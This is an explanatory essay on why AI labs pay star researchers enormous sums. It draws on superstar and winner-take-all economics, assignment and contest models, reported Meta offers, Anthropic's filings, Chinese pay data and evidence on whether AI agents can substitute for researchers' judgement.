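# Winner-take-all labour markets and the case for paying superstar AI researchers enormous compensation

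## What is the argument, and how much are star AI researchers paid?

AI companies compete for the people who design and train their models, and since 2025 they have offered a few of them pay packages of $100 million or more. Most of the bidding is among frontier labs, which train some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company earned $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*.

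Economists explain very high pay with two related ideas. Under the superstar effect, small differences in ability become large differences in pay, because one person's work can reach a large market and a greater amount of lesser work cannot replace it. In a winner-take-all market, reward depends on rank, so the best competitor takes most of the total. The common defence of AI researchers' pay packages applies the second idea to their employers. It holds that the leading company will take most of the reward, so a researcher who could help a company lead is worth very high pay.

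### The argument

1. The company that wins the race to build the leading AI will earn an enormous profit. The profit a company expects if it wins is the prize, written V.
2. Most of that profit goes to the leader, and companies close behind get far less.
3. A few researchers are good enough to shift a company's chance of winning.
4. A small shift in the chance of a huge prize is worth more than even a huge salary, so paying the salary is rational, although most such hires will disappoint.

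The conclusion rests on expected value, the average result of a gamble, found by multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that V is $1 trillion and that a star who works out raises the company's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $1 billion. If only one star hire in five works out (a hit rate, q, of 0.2), the average hire is worth $200 million. A company that pays $100 million for each then comes out ahead over many hires, even though four out of five give it nothing.

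A trillion dollars is not an outlandish figure by the standards of late 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the company's anticipated value at its stock-market debut at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, though a share price reflects all of a company's possible futures, including those in which it loses the race. The tenth of a percentage point is much less certain. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, makes the same race argument with a prize of perhaps tens of trillions of dollars a year from automating human labour, but its author admits knowing of no good way to quantify researcher quality.

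Ajay Agrawal, an economist of AI at the University of Toronto, clearly stated the premise about market structure in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025). If AI develops as other recent technologies did, he argued, one large language model will take the greatest share of the market, as Google did in search. Every company therefore hopes to own that model and spread its costs over hundreds of millions of users. The lead should last, he added, because users' ratings of a model's answers help to train the next version, so the most-used model gets the most help. "Nobody wants to fool around with a second-rate team," he said. His conclusion depends on AI following the pattern of those earlier technologies. Avi Goldfarb, who works at the same university's business school, told The Washington Post, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that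 it is unclear whether AI is a winner-take-all market, since in business "there can be lots of winners."

Goldfarb still thought that $100 million could be reasonable even without a race. Meta made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024, so someone who raised that by 10% would add over $6 billion a year. He did not claim that such a person exists, and said it was "not obvious" whether the stars are overpaid or underpaid.

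People inside the industry often compare pay with the cost of computing instead. In 凤凰网科技's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026), Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at the Chinese companies ByteDance and Meituan, calls 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) "not expensive" for a top model researcher. He reasons that training budgets run to tens of billions of yuan and that the team's efficiency may decide whether the model succeeds. The comparison alone proves little, because a sum can be tiny beside a data-centre budget and still be wasted. The argument is stronger where a researcher saves computing directly. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning estimates in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026) that a large training run that fails and has to restart can waste tens of millions of yuan within days, or even more than 100 million. Preventing one such failure would justify pay in the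 millions of dollars. Justifying $100 million would require either many such savings or the prize.

### Ordinary pay and star pay

Epoch AI's essay puts annual pay at about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers and over $30 million for superstars at frontier labs, roughly 600 times as much. Most of the superstars' colleagues earn around $1 million. Epoch AI calls these ballpark estimates, and some are better sourced than others. The postdoc figure comes from US National Science Foundation data and the figure for ordinary lab researchers from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, but the superstar figure comes from news reports that companies dispute.

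Research scientists at Meta earned from $305,000 to $581,000 in 2025, with a median near $400,000, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025). OpenAI's top researchers reportedly made over $10 million a year even before Meta tried to hire them away, according to *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025). Nolan also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered retention bonuses above $2 million, and equity above $20 million, to stop people from leaving for the start-up of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Meta's hiring campaign, which began in June 2025 after a lukewarm reception for its Llama 4 model, raised top offers from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions.

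### The Meta offers

The $100 million figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's rival OpenAI, who said on the podcast *Uncapped* that Meta had made "giant offers" to many of his staff, some with "$100 million signing bonuses" and more than that in yearly pay. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the sum combined several different items, 宁明亮Seerning reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate" but conceded that the best people command a premium. But Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. MacLellan writes that multiple sources confirmed both the signing bonuses and yearly packages of that size.

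Altman was trying to keep the staff in question, so he was not a neutral source, and neither was Meta. Part of their disagreement may be over the term "signing bonus", which means money paid on arrival. A package with the same headline value can pay out over years and lose value if the share price falls.

Three named researchers account for most of the other figures:

- **Ruoming Pang**, who had led Apple's foundation models team, joined Meta for more than $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg. Lutz, who relays the figure, gives neither the exact term nor the split between cash and stock.
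- **Matt Deitke**, then 24, received an offer of about $250 million in cash and stock over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year, after he had turned down half as much. The New York Times reported this in the summer of 2025.
- **Andrew Tulloch**, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, received an offer worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. The Wall Street Journal reported it, as Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* notes, and Meta disputed the figure.

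Tulloch's case shows how a reported offer can be mistaken for actual pay. The $1.5 billion figure assumed the maximum bonuses and an excellent run for Meta's shares, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays the Journal's reporting. Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms. Albergotti (2026) broke the news of his departure in September 2026, in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. Yet Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, writes of a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and who left after a year. That description confuses the offer Tulloch refused with the terms he later accepted.

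These are also extreme cases. Lutz mentions offers of up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year, but Axios, citing The New York Times, puts Meta's typical offer to an elite researcher in the tens of millions.

### Stock, rent and acquihires

Most of the money in such packages is stock, which usually vests, meaning that the employee comes to own the shares in instalments, often over four years, and forfeits the rest by leaving early. If a company grants $100 million in stock that vests over four years and the hire fails and leaves after one, it may have spent only a quarter of that. Lutz reports that some of Meta's grants vested at once, in which case the employee would forfeit nothing by leaving. Some packages instead contain options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed at the start. As Axios points out, an option is worthless if the share price ends up below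 that level. Holders of start-up shares must also find a way to sell them, as Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) notes of AI researchers in Israel.

Much of what a star earns is rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a person or company doing what they already do. A researcher who would do the same work for $1 million a year but is paid $50 million collects $49 million in rent. The employer gets no extra hours or talent for that $49 million, and pays it because another employer would. High pay is therefore poor evidence of how much better the researcher is than the next candidate.

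Companies sometimes hire researchers through an acquihire, a deal made mainly to obtain a start-up's staff. The buyer often licenses the start-up's technology and offers its team jobs, as Google did with the chatbot maker Character.AI in 2024. Meta used a variant in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI as part of a plan to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It is unclear how much of that sum was for Wang, because Meta also got nearly half of a working business. The gains from such deals can also be very uneven. 宁明亮Seerning warns that ordinary employees' options may end up worthless.

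### Company filings and reports from China in late 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, nearly all the information about pay was hearsay from recruiters, rivals and unnamed insiders. Anthropic then filed to go public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, and added third-quarter figures in an amendment of 2 November. Kabir reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation that quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month. That is about $1.28 million a year, averaged over all employees, not just researchers.

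Anthropic's stock-based pay for the quarter was $1.07 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The article also reports $32.3 billion in restricted stock (shares promised to employees) that Anthropic had granted but not yet recorded as an expense. Kabir's figures imply a staff of about 5,300, so if all of that stock belongs to current employees, it averages about $6 million each. Anthropic pays no cash on the day it grants the stock. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces the percentage of the company they own.

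Pay took about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter, which was $17 billion according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Computing and infrastructure took $9.9 billion, nearly six times as much as pay, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Pay was still large relative to Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million. The company's adjusted profit leaves out stock pay and charitable charges.

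Sacra's profile also shows how someone can reach $100 million without being offered that much. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, almost 16 times as much. An employee who held $10 million in stock at the first date would have held over $150 million on paper at the second, before accounting for dilution from new shares sold to investors in between. Employees could turn some of their stock into cash, since the company arranged for them to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares in February 2026. Agrawal had said that one reason people turned Meta down was that they held equity in a younger company and thought it might end up worth more than the offer.

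Pay in China is lower but similarly concentrated among a few people. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the 2026 hiring market, says that a handful of people on each company's model team earn over 100 million yuan a year, and 10 to 20 at each large company earn above 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). Ordinary algorithm researchers get 2 to 3 million yuan, and doctoral interns in core areas get as much as 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. One doctoral candidate described a 6 million yuan package of cash, ByteDance options, shares tied to its chatbot Doubao, and a bonus. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives a lower top figure, 20 million yuan for elite specialists, and says that 10 million is now routine for core staff with three to five years of experience.

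Recruiters, who gain from high pay, supplied many of these numbers, so the direction of pay is easier to trust than the amounts. The gap between top researchers and those just below them has widened as demand for the second group has weakened. Wei says the market turned in 2026, as competition narrowed to a few companies and some graduates with strong publications struggled to get interviews. ChinaTechNews likewise describes tighter hiring standards alongside record pay for proven people.

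### What the argument needs

Large payments do not show that the argument behind them is sound, since companies can overpay. Even if it is sound for one company, it does not follow that all the companies together, or society, gain from the bidding. For a single employer to be right to pay, these conditions have to hold:

- The prize must go mostly to the leader and must survive competition, so that rivals cannot soon copy the winning model or force its price down.
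- A small lead in research effort must noticeably raise the chance of winning, a property called decisiveness and written r.
- The researcher must add something to that lead that several cheaper people, or more computing, could not.
- The hit rate must be high enough, and failures cheap enough to end, for the successes to pay for the rest.
- The bidding must leave the employer part of the gain, instead of handing all of it to the researcher as rent.
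- Leakage, the loss of exclusive know-how through departing staff, publication or imitation, must be slow enough for the employer to profit first.
- The star's performance must have portability, which is to say that enough of it must survive the change of employer.

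## Why can a small difference in ability produce a very large difference in pay?

The idea that a star must add something several cheaper people could not comes from the American economist Sherwin Rosen. In his 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars*, he tried to explain why a few performers earn many times as much as others who are nearly as good. He gave two reasons. A performer can reach many more people at little extra cost, as with a recording, and quantity does not replace quality, so hearing two ordinary singers does not make up for missing a great one.

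Pay becomes very unequal only when less able people are poor substitutes for the best and one person can serve a very large market. Two average surgeons cannot replace a great one, but the great one can treat only so many patients, so the rest go elsewhere. A large power station serves millions of homes, but electricity from another plant is just as good, so nobody pays extra for the best. Recorded music meets both conditions. Every listener who slightly prefers one singer can have that singer for the same price as any other, so a singer who is only slightly better can win most of the audience.

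Pay in different occupations fits this pattern. In US labour statistics that Epoch AI compared, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, against 1.4 times for truck drivers. But acting and driving differ in many ways besides reach. Television gives a better test because it arrived in some cities before others. *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Autor (2026), presents the economist Felix Koenig's study of its arrival. Before videotape was introduced in the mid-1950s, stations filmed their shows locally, so each station widened the reach of entertainers in its own area, multiplying the potential audience of the biggest show there by about 4.5. The share of entertainers who ranked among the top 1% of American earners nearly doubled, while less talented entertainers lost work. Rosen's mechanism was clearly at work, but its effect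 was weaker than a simple reading of the theory suggests. Doubling the audience raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by only 11 or 12%.

Even in the arts, economists disagree about how much talent explains stardom, as Adler describes in *Stardom and Talent* (2005). Rosen thought that stars were more talented than their rivals, but by much less than their success suggests. Adler's own theory is that stars can emerge among equally talented people, because fans enjoy an artist more when they can share the interest with others. Fame may be useful to an AI company for a related reason, since well-known researchers attract other recruits. Axios noted in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (June 2026) that one or two key hires can help bring in more people and that a major departure can set off others.

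### How pay rises along a ranking

A researcher's reach comes from their employer, because they work for one employer and do not sell to the public. Economists use assignment models in this case to work out who is employed where and at what pay. Jan Tinbergen introduced these models in the 1950s, and Michael Sattinger developed them in the 1970s. Sattinger's reasoning depends partly on a company being unable to combine several mediocre people into one excellent one. Terviö applied the model to chief executives in *The Difference That CEOs Make* (2008), and Autor sets out the steps.

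Suppose each company hires one person. Let a be the person's ability and b the company's scale, meaning the money it makes from each unit of ability, so the person's output is a × b. If we rank people from least to most able and companies from smallest to largest, a[i] is the ability of the person at rank i and b[i] is the scale of the company at rank i.

The best person goes to the largest company, because extra ability adds the most output there. If two companies swapped people, so that the better person worked at the smaller company, total output would fall by the difference in ability times the difference in scale. The larger company can therefore always outbid the smaller one.

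Pay, written w[i], has to leave every company content with its own hire. Take two neighbours in the ranking. The larger company must not prefer to save money by taking the slightly worse person, so the pay gap between the two people cannot exceed their ability gap times the larger company's scale. The smaller company must not want to bid for the better person, so the pay gap cannot be less than the ability gap times the smaller company's scale. When the neighbours are very close together, the two companies have almost the same scale and the limits meet:

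w′[i] = b[i] · a′[i]

Here a′[i] is the rate at which ability rises with rank, and w′[i] is the rate at which pay rises with rank. Near the top, a′[i] can be tiny and pay will still rise steeply if b[i] is very large. A person's total pay is the lowest-ranked person's pay plus the increases at each rank up to their own, so it depends on the people and companies below them and not on those above.

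In a hypothetical example, three researchers have abilities of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, so each would produce about 1% more than the next one down at the same lab. But a unit of ability yields $1 billion at the smallest of three labs, $10 billion at the middle one and $100 billion at the largest.

| Ability | Yield per unit of ability at the lab | Output | Pay above the next researcher down |
|---|---|---|---|
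| 1.00 | $1 billion | $1 billion | none |
| 1.01 | $10 billion | $10.1 billion | $10 million to $100 million |
| 1.02 | $100 billion | $102 billion | $100 million to $1 billion |

The best researcher earns between $100 million and $1 billion more than the second. The lower figure is what the middle lab would gain in output by replacing its own researcher with the best one (0.01 × $10 billion), so the top lab has to offer at least that much extra. The higher figure is what the top lab gains in output by having the best researcher instead of the second (0.01 × $100 billion). If the difference in pay were any larger, the top lab would prefer the second. Terviö's formula gives a single figure because it assumes that people and companies differ by tiny steps, which leaves nothing to bargain over. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and the steps between them are large, so pay depends partly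 on bargaining.

If the least able of the three researchers earns $1 million, the best, who is 2% more able, earns at least $111 million. Most of that gap comes from the differences in the labs' scale. If all three labs were as small as the smallest, each step up in ability would add $10 million, and the best researcher would earn $21 million.

The value of a researcher's ability also depends on where everyone else works. Suppose the best researcher's ability fell to 1.00. The second-best would move to the top lab, the others would fill the remaining places, and total output would drop by $1.1 billion. The same loss of ability by someone who stayed at the smallest lab would reduce output by $20 million.

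### How little chief executives seem to differ

If pay gaps come from ability gaps multiplied by company scale, economists can estimate the ability gaps from data on pay and scale. Gabaix and Landier did this for the largest US companies in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). The median pay of their 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million in 2004, and the 250th-largest company was worth $25 billion. They estimated that replacing that company's chief executive with the best in the country for one year, at no extra salary, would increase its market value by only 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet in the same calibration, the best chief executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th.

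Gabaix and Landier offer a simple check that does not need the full model. Suppose a company worth $25 billion declines to hire a better chief executive who would cost $25 million more. The better candidate must then be worth less than an extra $25 million to the company, or 0.1% of its value.

Terviö reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He found that chief executives' pay varies mostly because their companies differ, and that the differences in their ability are small. Small differences can still add up to a lot of money. In his slides *Difference That CEOs Make* (2007), the scarce ability of the chief executives at the 1,000 largest companies was worth $21 billion to $25 billion in 2004, or over $20 million per company, compared with having the least able of them run every company.

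Both estimates show that a competitive market could produce very unequal pay from tiny differences in ability. They cannot show that the pay is deserved, because they assume that boards pay what ability is worth, and anyone who thinks that boards overpay will reject that assumption. Gabaix and Landier add that their figure measures ability as the market estimates it from an imperfect record, and that true ability surely varies more.

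The theory has a good but uneven record of explaining chief executives' pay. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, tested it on years outside the original data. Company values fell by 17% from 2007 to 2009, and chief executives' pay fell by 28%. From 2009 to 2011, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%. But the simple version of the theory fails for the United States before 1970, when pay hardly moved for more than three decades, and for Japan in the 1980s, when company values rose sharply without a similar rise in pay. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies in both cases may have promoted from within instead of bidding for outsiders. AI companies plainly bid for outsiders, so the theory fits them better.

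Gabaix and Landier's model also implies that if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, pay at every company roughly doubles, because they all compete for the same people. If 10% decide to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. These figures come from the model, not from measurements. Still, a single determined bidder such as Meta could have raised AI researchers' pay across the industry since 2025 without any change in their ability.

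### What is scarce in an AI lab

AI companies have the scale that the theory requires. ChatGPT serves almost a billion users with a few underlying models, as Epoch AI points out, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user at once. It can also reduce the cost of serving them. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a 1% saving would be worth almost $400 million a year.

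Most researchers, however, influence only part of a lab's work. Gabaix and Landier extended their model to executives below the top by treating each one as the head of a smaller company. With their numbers, a job with one-eighth of the impact pays half as much. The same mechanism may apply to AI researchers, but those numbers cannot, because the 30-fold pay gap that Epoch AI estimates between superstars and their ordinary colleagues would then require a 27,000-fold difference in the impact of their jobs.

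It is harder to show that several good researchers cannot replace a great one. Epoch AI's argument that they cannot rests on the shortage of computing power. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar has better judgement about which experiments are worth running, often called research taste, and so learns something from three of them, while a very good researcher learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers produces more proposals but no more experiments, so the lab still learns from only two.

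If a lab can buy more computing, the cost of doing so probably limits what this judgement is worth. A very good researcher would need 15 experiments to learn as much as the superstar does from ten. If each experiment costs, say, $10 million, the superstar saves the lab $50 million per round, and the lab has no reason to pay more than that. The superstar is worth more only if the lab can't get the extra computing in time. Epoch AI's example also assumes that a group of very good researchers chooses no better than one of them alone. That may be wrong, since colleagues can argue over proposals and catch each other's mistakes.

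In the example, the superstar is one and a half times as productive as the colleague, and with a billion users even that could lead to a very large difference in pay. Epoch AI therefore warns that a 100-fold pay gap does not show a 100-fold gap in ability. This matters to people who expect AI to copy researchers' work, because a simulated star might speed up research much less than one would expect from the star's salary. But the pay gap does not show that the ability gap is modest either. Epoch AI considers in a footnote that good research may require several skills that multiply each other, in which case a few people who are strong in all of them could be far more productive than the rest. Some of the pay may also reflect trade secrets or skill at managing a team.

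### When another star adds little

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares possible improvements to apples on a tree, where each unit of effort finds a fixed share of the apples that are left. If one researcher working alone would find 20% of the apples in a year, a second would add 16% of the total, a third 12.8% and a tenth less than 3%. Epoch AI draws the lesson for pay that one more superstar may not be worth much where there are already many.

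Cunningham and Shetty, who work at the AI evaluation group METR, built the model to compare people with AI agents, which can reach only the lower branches. The same arithmetic applies to two grades of researcher. Suppose ordinary researchers can reach only the lower 80% of the apples, stars can reach them all, and both find a fifth of what they can reach each year. After 20 years of ordinary effort, the low branches are nearly bare. Another year of ordinary effort would add about 0.2% of the original apples, whereas a star's first year would add 4.2%, over 20 times as much. By the tenth year of star effort, the addition would fall to 0.6%. On these numbers, a lab should pay a great deal for its first star and much less for its tenth, which is a problem for a company that tries to hire dozens at once.

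How quickly the value falls depends on how you measure it. The tenth star picks far fewer apples than the first, but each picks a fifth of what remains. If what matters is the remaining inefficiency, and cutting it by a fifth is always worth the same amount, each extra researcher is worth as much as the last. Cunningham and Shetty therefore describe human effort as having a constant proportional return. The model also leaves out the possibility that one discovery makes others possible, and it assumes that researchers search independently. Epoch AI notes that people can coordinate and have different ideas, both of which would slow the decline.

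But coordination also has limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of AI-driven growth must account for both how much research effort is available and how much of it people can use at once. Any such limit is a reason to hire better researchers rather than more of them.

### Can AI agents replace judgement with numbers?

AI agents make some research effort very cheap, so a lab could try to replace one person's judgement with thousands of attempts. In the apple-picking model, agents search faster per dollar than people do but cannot reach the top of the tree. The lab does best to spend on agents until the low apples become scarce, and then on people. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in early 2026 that agents could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by as much as a professional would in a week to a month before stalling,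 and running a second agent did not double the gain.

The paper's evidence came partly from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon, a training method developed by people, cut the time by 21%, while two improvements made with AI saved roughly 1% each. Those AI improvements were made several model generations ago. In the paper's model, better agents can find harder improvements, and people lose their advantage entirely once agents can find the hardest ones.

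By August 2026 AI agents were beating experienced researchers at one type of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery of the user. Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. They proposed training methods, tested each with about half an hour of training on one chip, and built on whatever scored best. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

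The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct contest. But the difference in the number of attempts matters for the theory of superstar pay, because about 150 cheap attempts beat one careful idea, so quantity did replace quality. Agents that started from a researcher's idea also did no better than agents that chose their own.

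This worked because each attempt was cheap and a computer could score it. Large training runs have neither advantage, and no lab can run 150 of them to see which works. Cunningham and Shetty likewise expect pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, to be harder for agents to improve, because testing a change at full scale takes so long and costs so much. Cheap agents may even make good judgement more valuable there, since they add to the proposals competing for the same computing power. Axios reports that companies trying to automate research still place "extraordinary value" on the few people who can direct it.

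*AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) explains how AI could raise or lower top experts' pay. Autonomous agents with only basic knowledge replace junior staff and let top experts apply their judgement more widely, which raises the experts' pay. Autonomous agents with expert knowledge replace the experts too. In September 2025 Garicano placed most AI in the basic category. As of late 2026, AI's technical knowledge can no longer safely be called basic, so the effect on researchers' pay depends heavily on whether AI also has the judgement to choose between research ideas.

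AI models have done poorly at judging research proposals in tests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and about 50% for guessing.

The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project will succeed. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that it allowed too few resources for a considered opinion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared over 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. When reviewers did not know which ideas came from AI, the models'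 proposals compared worst with the human papers on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared were the weakest, so the models do not seem to have found good ideas that people had missed.

However, models may be able to learn research taste. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches in management. Models trained further on journals' publication decisions judged better than both the leading models and human experts. Journal decisions record what editors liked, but a frontier lab also has records of its experiments and their results. If a model learned from those records to choose experiments as well as a star does, it could assess every proposal in the lab, and the star's judgement would no longer be scarce.

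## How does a winner-take-all prize raise the value of one hire, and is there such a prize in AI?

Even a star researcher's judgement is worth $100 million to a lab only if slightly better research brings in far more money. This can happen in a winner-take-all race, where a hire is worth the change in the lab's chance of winning multiplied by the prize, V. People who defend star pay usually take that change for granted, but it depends on how good the star is, how close the race is and how much luck is involved.

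Economists study such races with the theory of contests, which deals with rivals who each spend effort to win something, as in lawsuits, lobbying, wars and patent races. Its most common formula, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, gives a lab's chance of winning as:

P = x^r / (the sum of x^r over all the labs, including this one)

Here x is a lab's research effort, measured by how much useful research it does, so a person who picks better experiments raises x without adding staff or chips.

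The exponent r measures how decisive a lead in research is. Suppose two labs compete and one does 10% more research than the other. It wins 52% of the time if r is 1, 72% if r is 10 and 99% if r is 50. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe contests with a low r as noisy. The race approaches a lottery in which effort makes no difference as r falls towards zero, and a certain win for the lab with the most research as r rises without limit. Their survey also explains that if each lab's result is its effort multiplied by luck, and the best result wins, then one particular distribution of luck produces exactly Tullock's formula. The more widely luck varies, the lower r is.

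### What a small improvement is worth

Suppose five labs each do 100 units of research and r is 1, so each has a 20% chance of winning. If one of them reaches 101 units, its chance becomes 101/501, or 20.16%. In general, a 1% rise in a lab's research effort raises P by about r·P(1 − P) percentage points. The formula includes 1 − P because the lab's extra research also raises the denominator.

If a lab with P = 0.2 and r = 1 is in a race for $1 trillion, a hire who lifts its effective research by 0.1% raises its chance of winning by 0.016 of a percentage point, which is worth $160 million. One more average member would add about 0.1% to a research staff of 1,000 if effort simply added up. The table gives the value of the same 0.1% improvement to labs in other positions, without allowing for hires that fail.

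| Chance of winning before the hire | Value if r = 1 | Value if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | $59 million |
| 20% | $160 million | $480 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $750 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $270 million |

These amounts are the most a lab should pay, and the cost of computing can again lower that maximum. If Anthropic could get 0.1% more research by spending 0.1% more on computing and infrastructure, a star who added as much research would be worth at most about $40 million a year to it.

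The formula treats rivals' effort as fixed, although they may respond by hiring stars of their own. It also assumes that the relative chances of two contestants do not depend on who else takes part, which Corchón questions in *The theory of contests*. He gives the example of a sports league in which a third team's results decide which of the other two comes top. In AI, a cheap new model might take customers from a budget supplier but none from an expensive one. The $160 million is therefore a rough guide, and r is especially hard to estimate because labs keep much of their research secret.

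### Labs that are far behind

A lab with a 2% chance of winning gets only $20 million from a hire who would be worth $160 million to a lab with a 20% chance, because a 0.1% improvement barely changes its chance of winning. A lab that is almost certain to win gains equally little. By this reasoning, labs in a close race should make the highest bids.

Yet Meta, which began its hiring campaign after a disappointing model, made some of the highest offers. One explanation is that it was trying to greatly increase its chance of winning. If the prize is $1 trillion, going from a 2% chance to a 20% chance would be worth $180 billion. That would take about 12 times as much effective research if r is 1, which no plausible group of hires could supply, but only 2.3 times as much if r is 3.

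Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, worked out when each addition to effort brings a bigger gain than the last. This never happens if r is 1 or less, but if r is 3, it happens until the lab's chance of winning reaches one in three. A company that starts far behind in a decisive race may therefore be right to hire a group of stars even when hiring just one of them would be wrong. This effect works against the diminishing returns in the apple-picking model, where the tenth star finds much less than the first, and it is unclear which was stronger at Meta.

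The comparison between leading and trailing labs also assumes that a hire improves research by the same percentage at any lab. That makes sense for someone who chooses experiments, because a bigger lab runs more of them. But someone who arrives with a finished idea may add the same absolute amount to any lab. If r is 1, an addition worth $160 million to a lab with a 20% chance of winning is worth $196 million to a lab with a 2% chance, because it is a much larger share of the smaller lab's research.

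Hirshleifer proposed an alternative formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. Even a side that makes no effort then keeps some chance of winning the prize, or some share of it. He thought this formula suited conflicts with refuges and imperfect information. It may also suit companies that have other customers to fall back on, such as Meta with its social networks. They have less to fear from losing, so they have less reason to pay for a better chance of winning.

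### One winner or several

Much of the theory assumes that one contestant gets everything, which Dickson et al. call an imperfect assumption for many real situations. Hirshleifer and Corchón both point out that P can equally stand for a share of the prize. Suppose the labs split $1 trillion in proportion to their research, which is what the formula gives when r is 1. A lab that does 20% of the research then receives $200 billion for certain, which is the same as the expected value of a 20% chance of $1 trillion. The hire who lifts the lab's research by 0.1% raises its share to 20.016%, so the hire is again worth $160 million.

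This holds for a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about the average result. A company that could go bankrupt might prefer the certain share. Apart from that case, the argument for enormous pay does not depend on there being a single winner, so Goldfarb's remark that business can have lots of winners does not refute it.

The argument does need profit. If one lab wins the whole market but the threat of imitation keeps its prices so low that V is only $50 billion, the same hire is worth $8 million, a twentieth of the hire's value in a market where several labs share $1 trillion. Decisiveness matters just as much. If research effort hardly affects who gets the money, even an enormous prize gives a lab little reason to pay for more research.

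### How large is the prize?

Estimates of V vary enormously. The tens of trillions of dollars a year in Epoch AI's essay is what automating human labour could be worth. Competition could pass most of that value to customers as lower prices, so the figure is an upper limit on what a company might earn.

Share prices suggest a smaller figure, such as the $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion Tully gave for Anthropic. Calculating V from a valuation requires an estimate of what the company would be worth if it lost. Suppose investors value a company at $1.8 trillion and give it an even chance of winning. If losing would leave it worthless, winning must be worth $3.6 trillion. If it would still be worth $1 trillion, winning must be worth $2.6 trillion, and the gap between winning and losing is $1.6 trillion.

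The V that matters for hiring is the gap between what the company is worth if it comes first and what it is worth if it doesn't, since a star can only move it from one outcome to the other. Investors might expect the company to be worth $1.8 trillion whoever comes first, in which case the gap is zero. High valuations therefore don't prove that there is a race, though a trillion dollars is a reasonable figure for an example.

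### Reasons to expect a lasting lead

A lead is worth more if it lasts. Suppose being ahead brings in $100 billion a year in profit. If the lead is permanent, and the company discounts future profit at 10% a year, the prize is worth about $1 trillion today and the hire in the main example is worth $160 million. If the labs have to race again every year, and the hire's contribution is out of date after a year, the hire is worth only $16 million.

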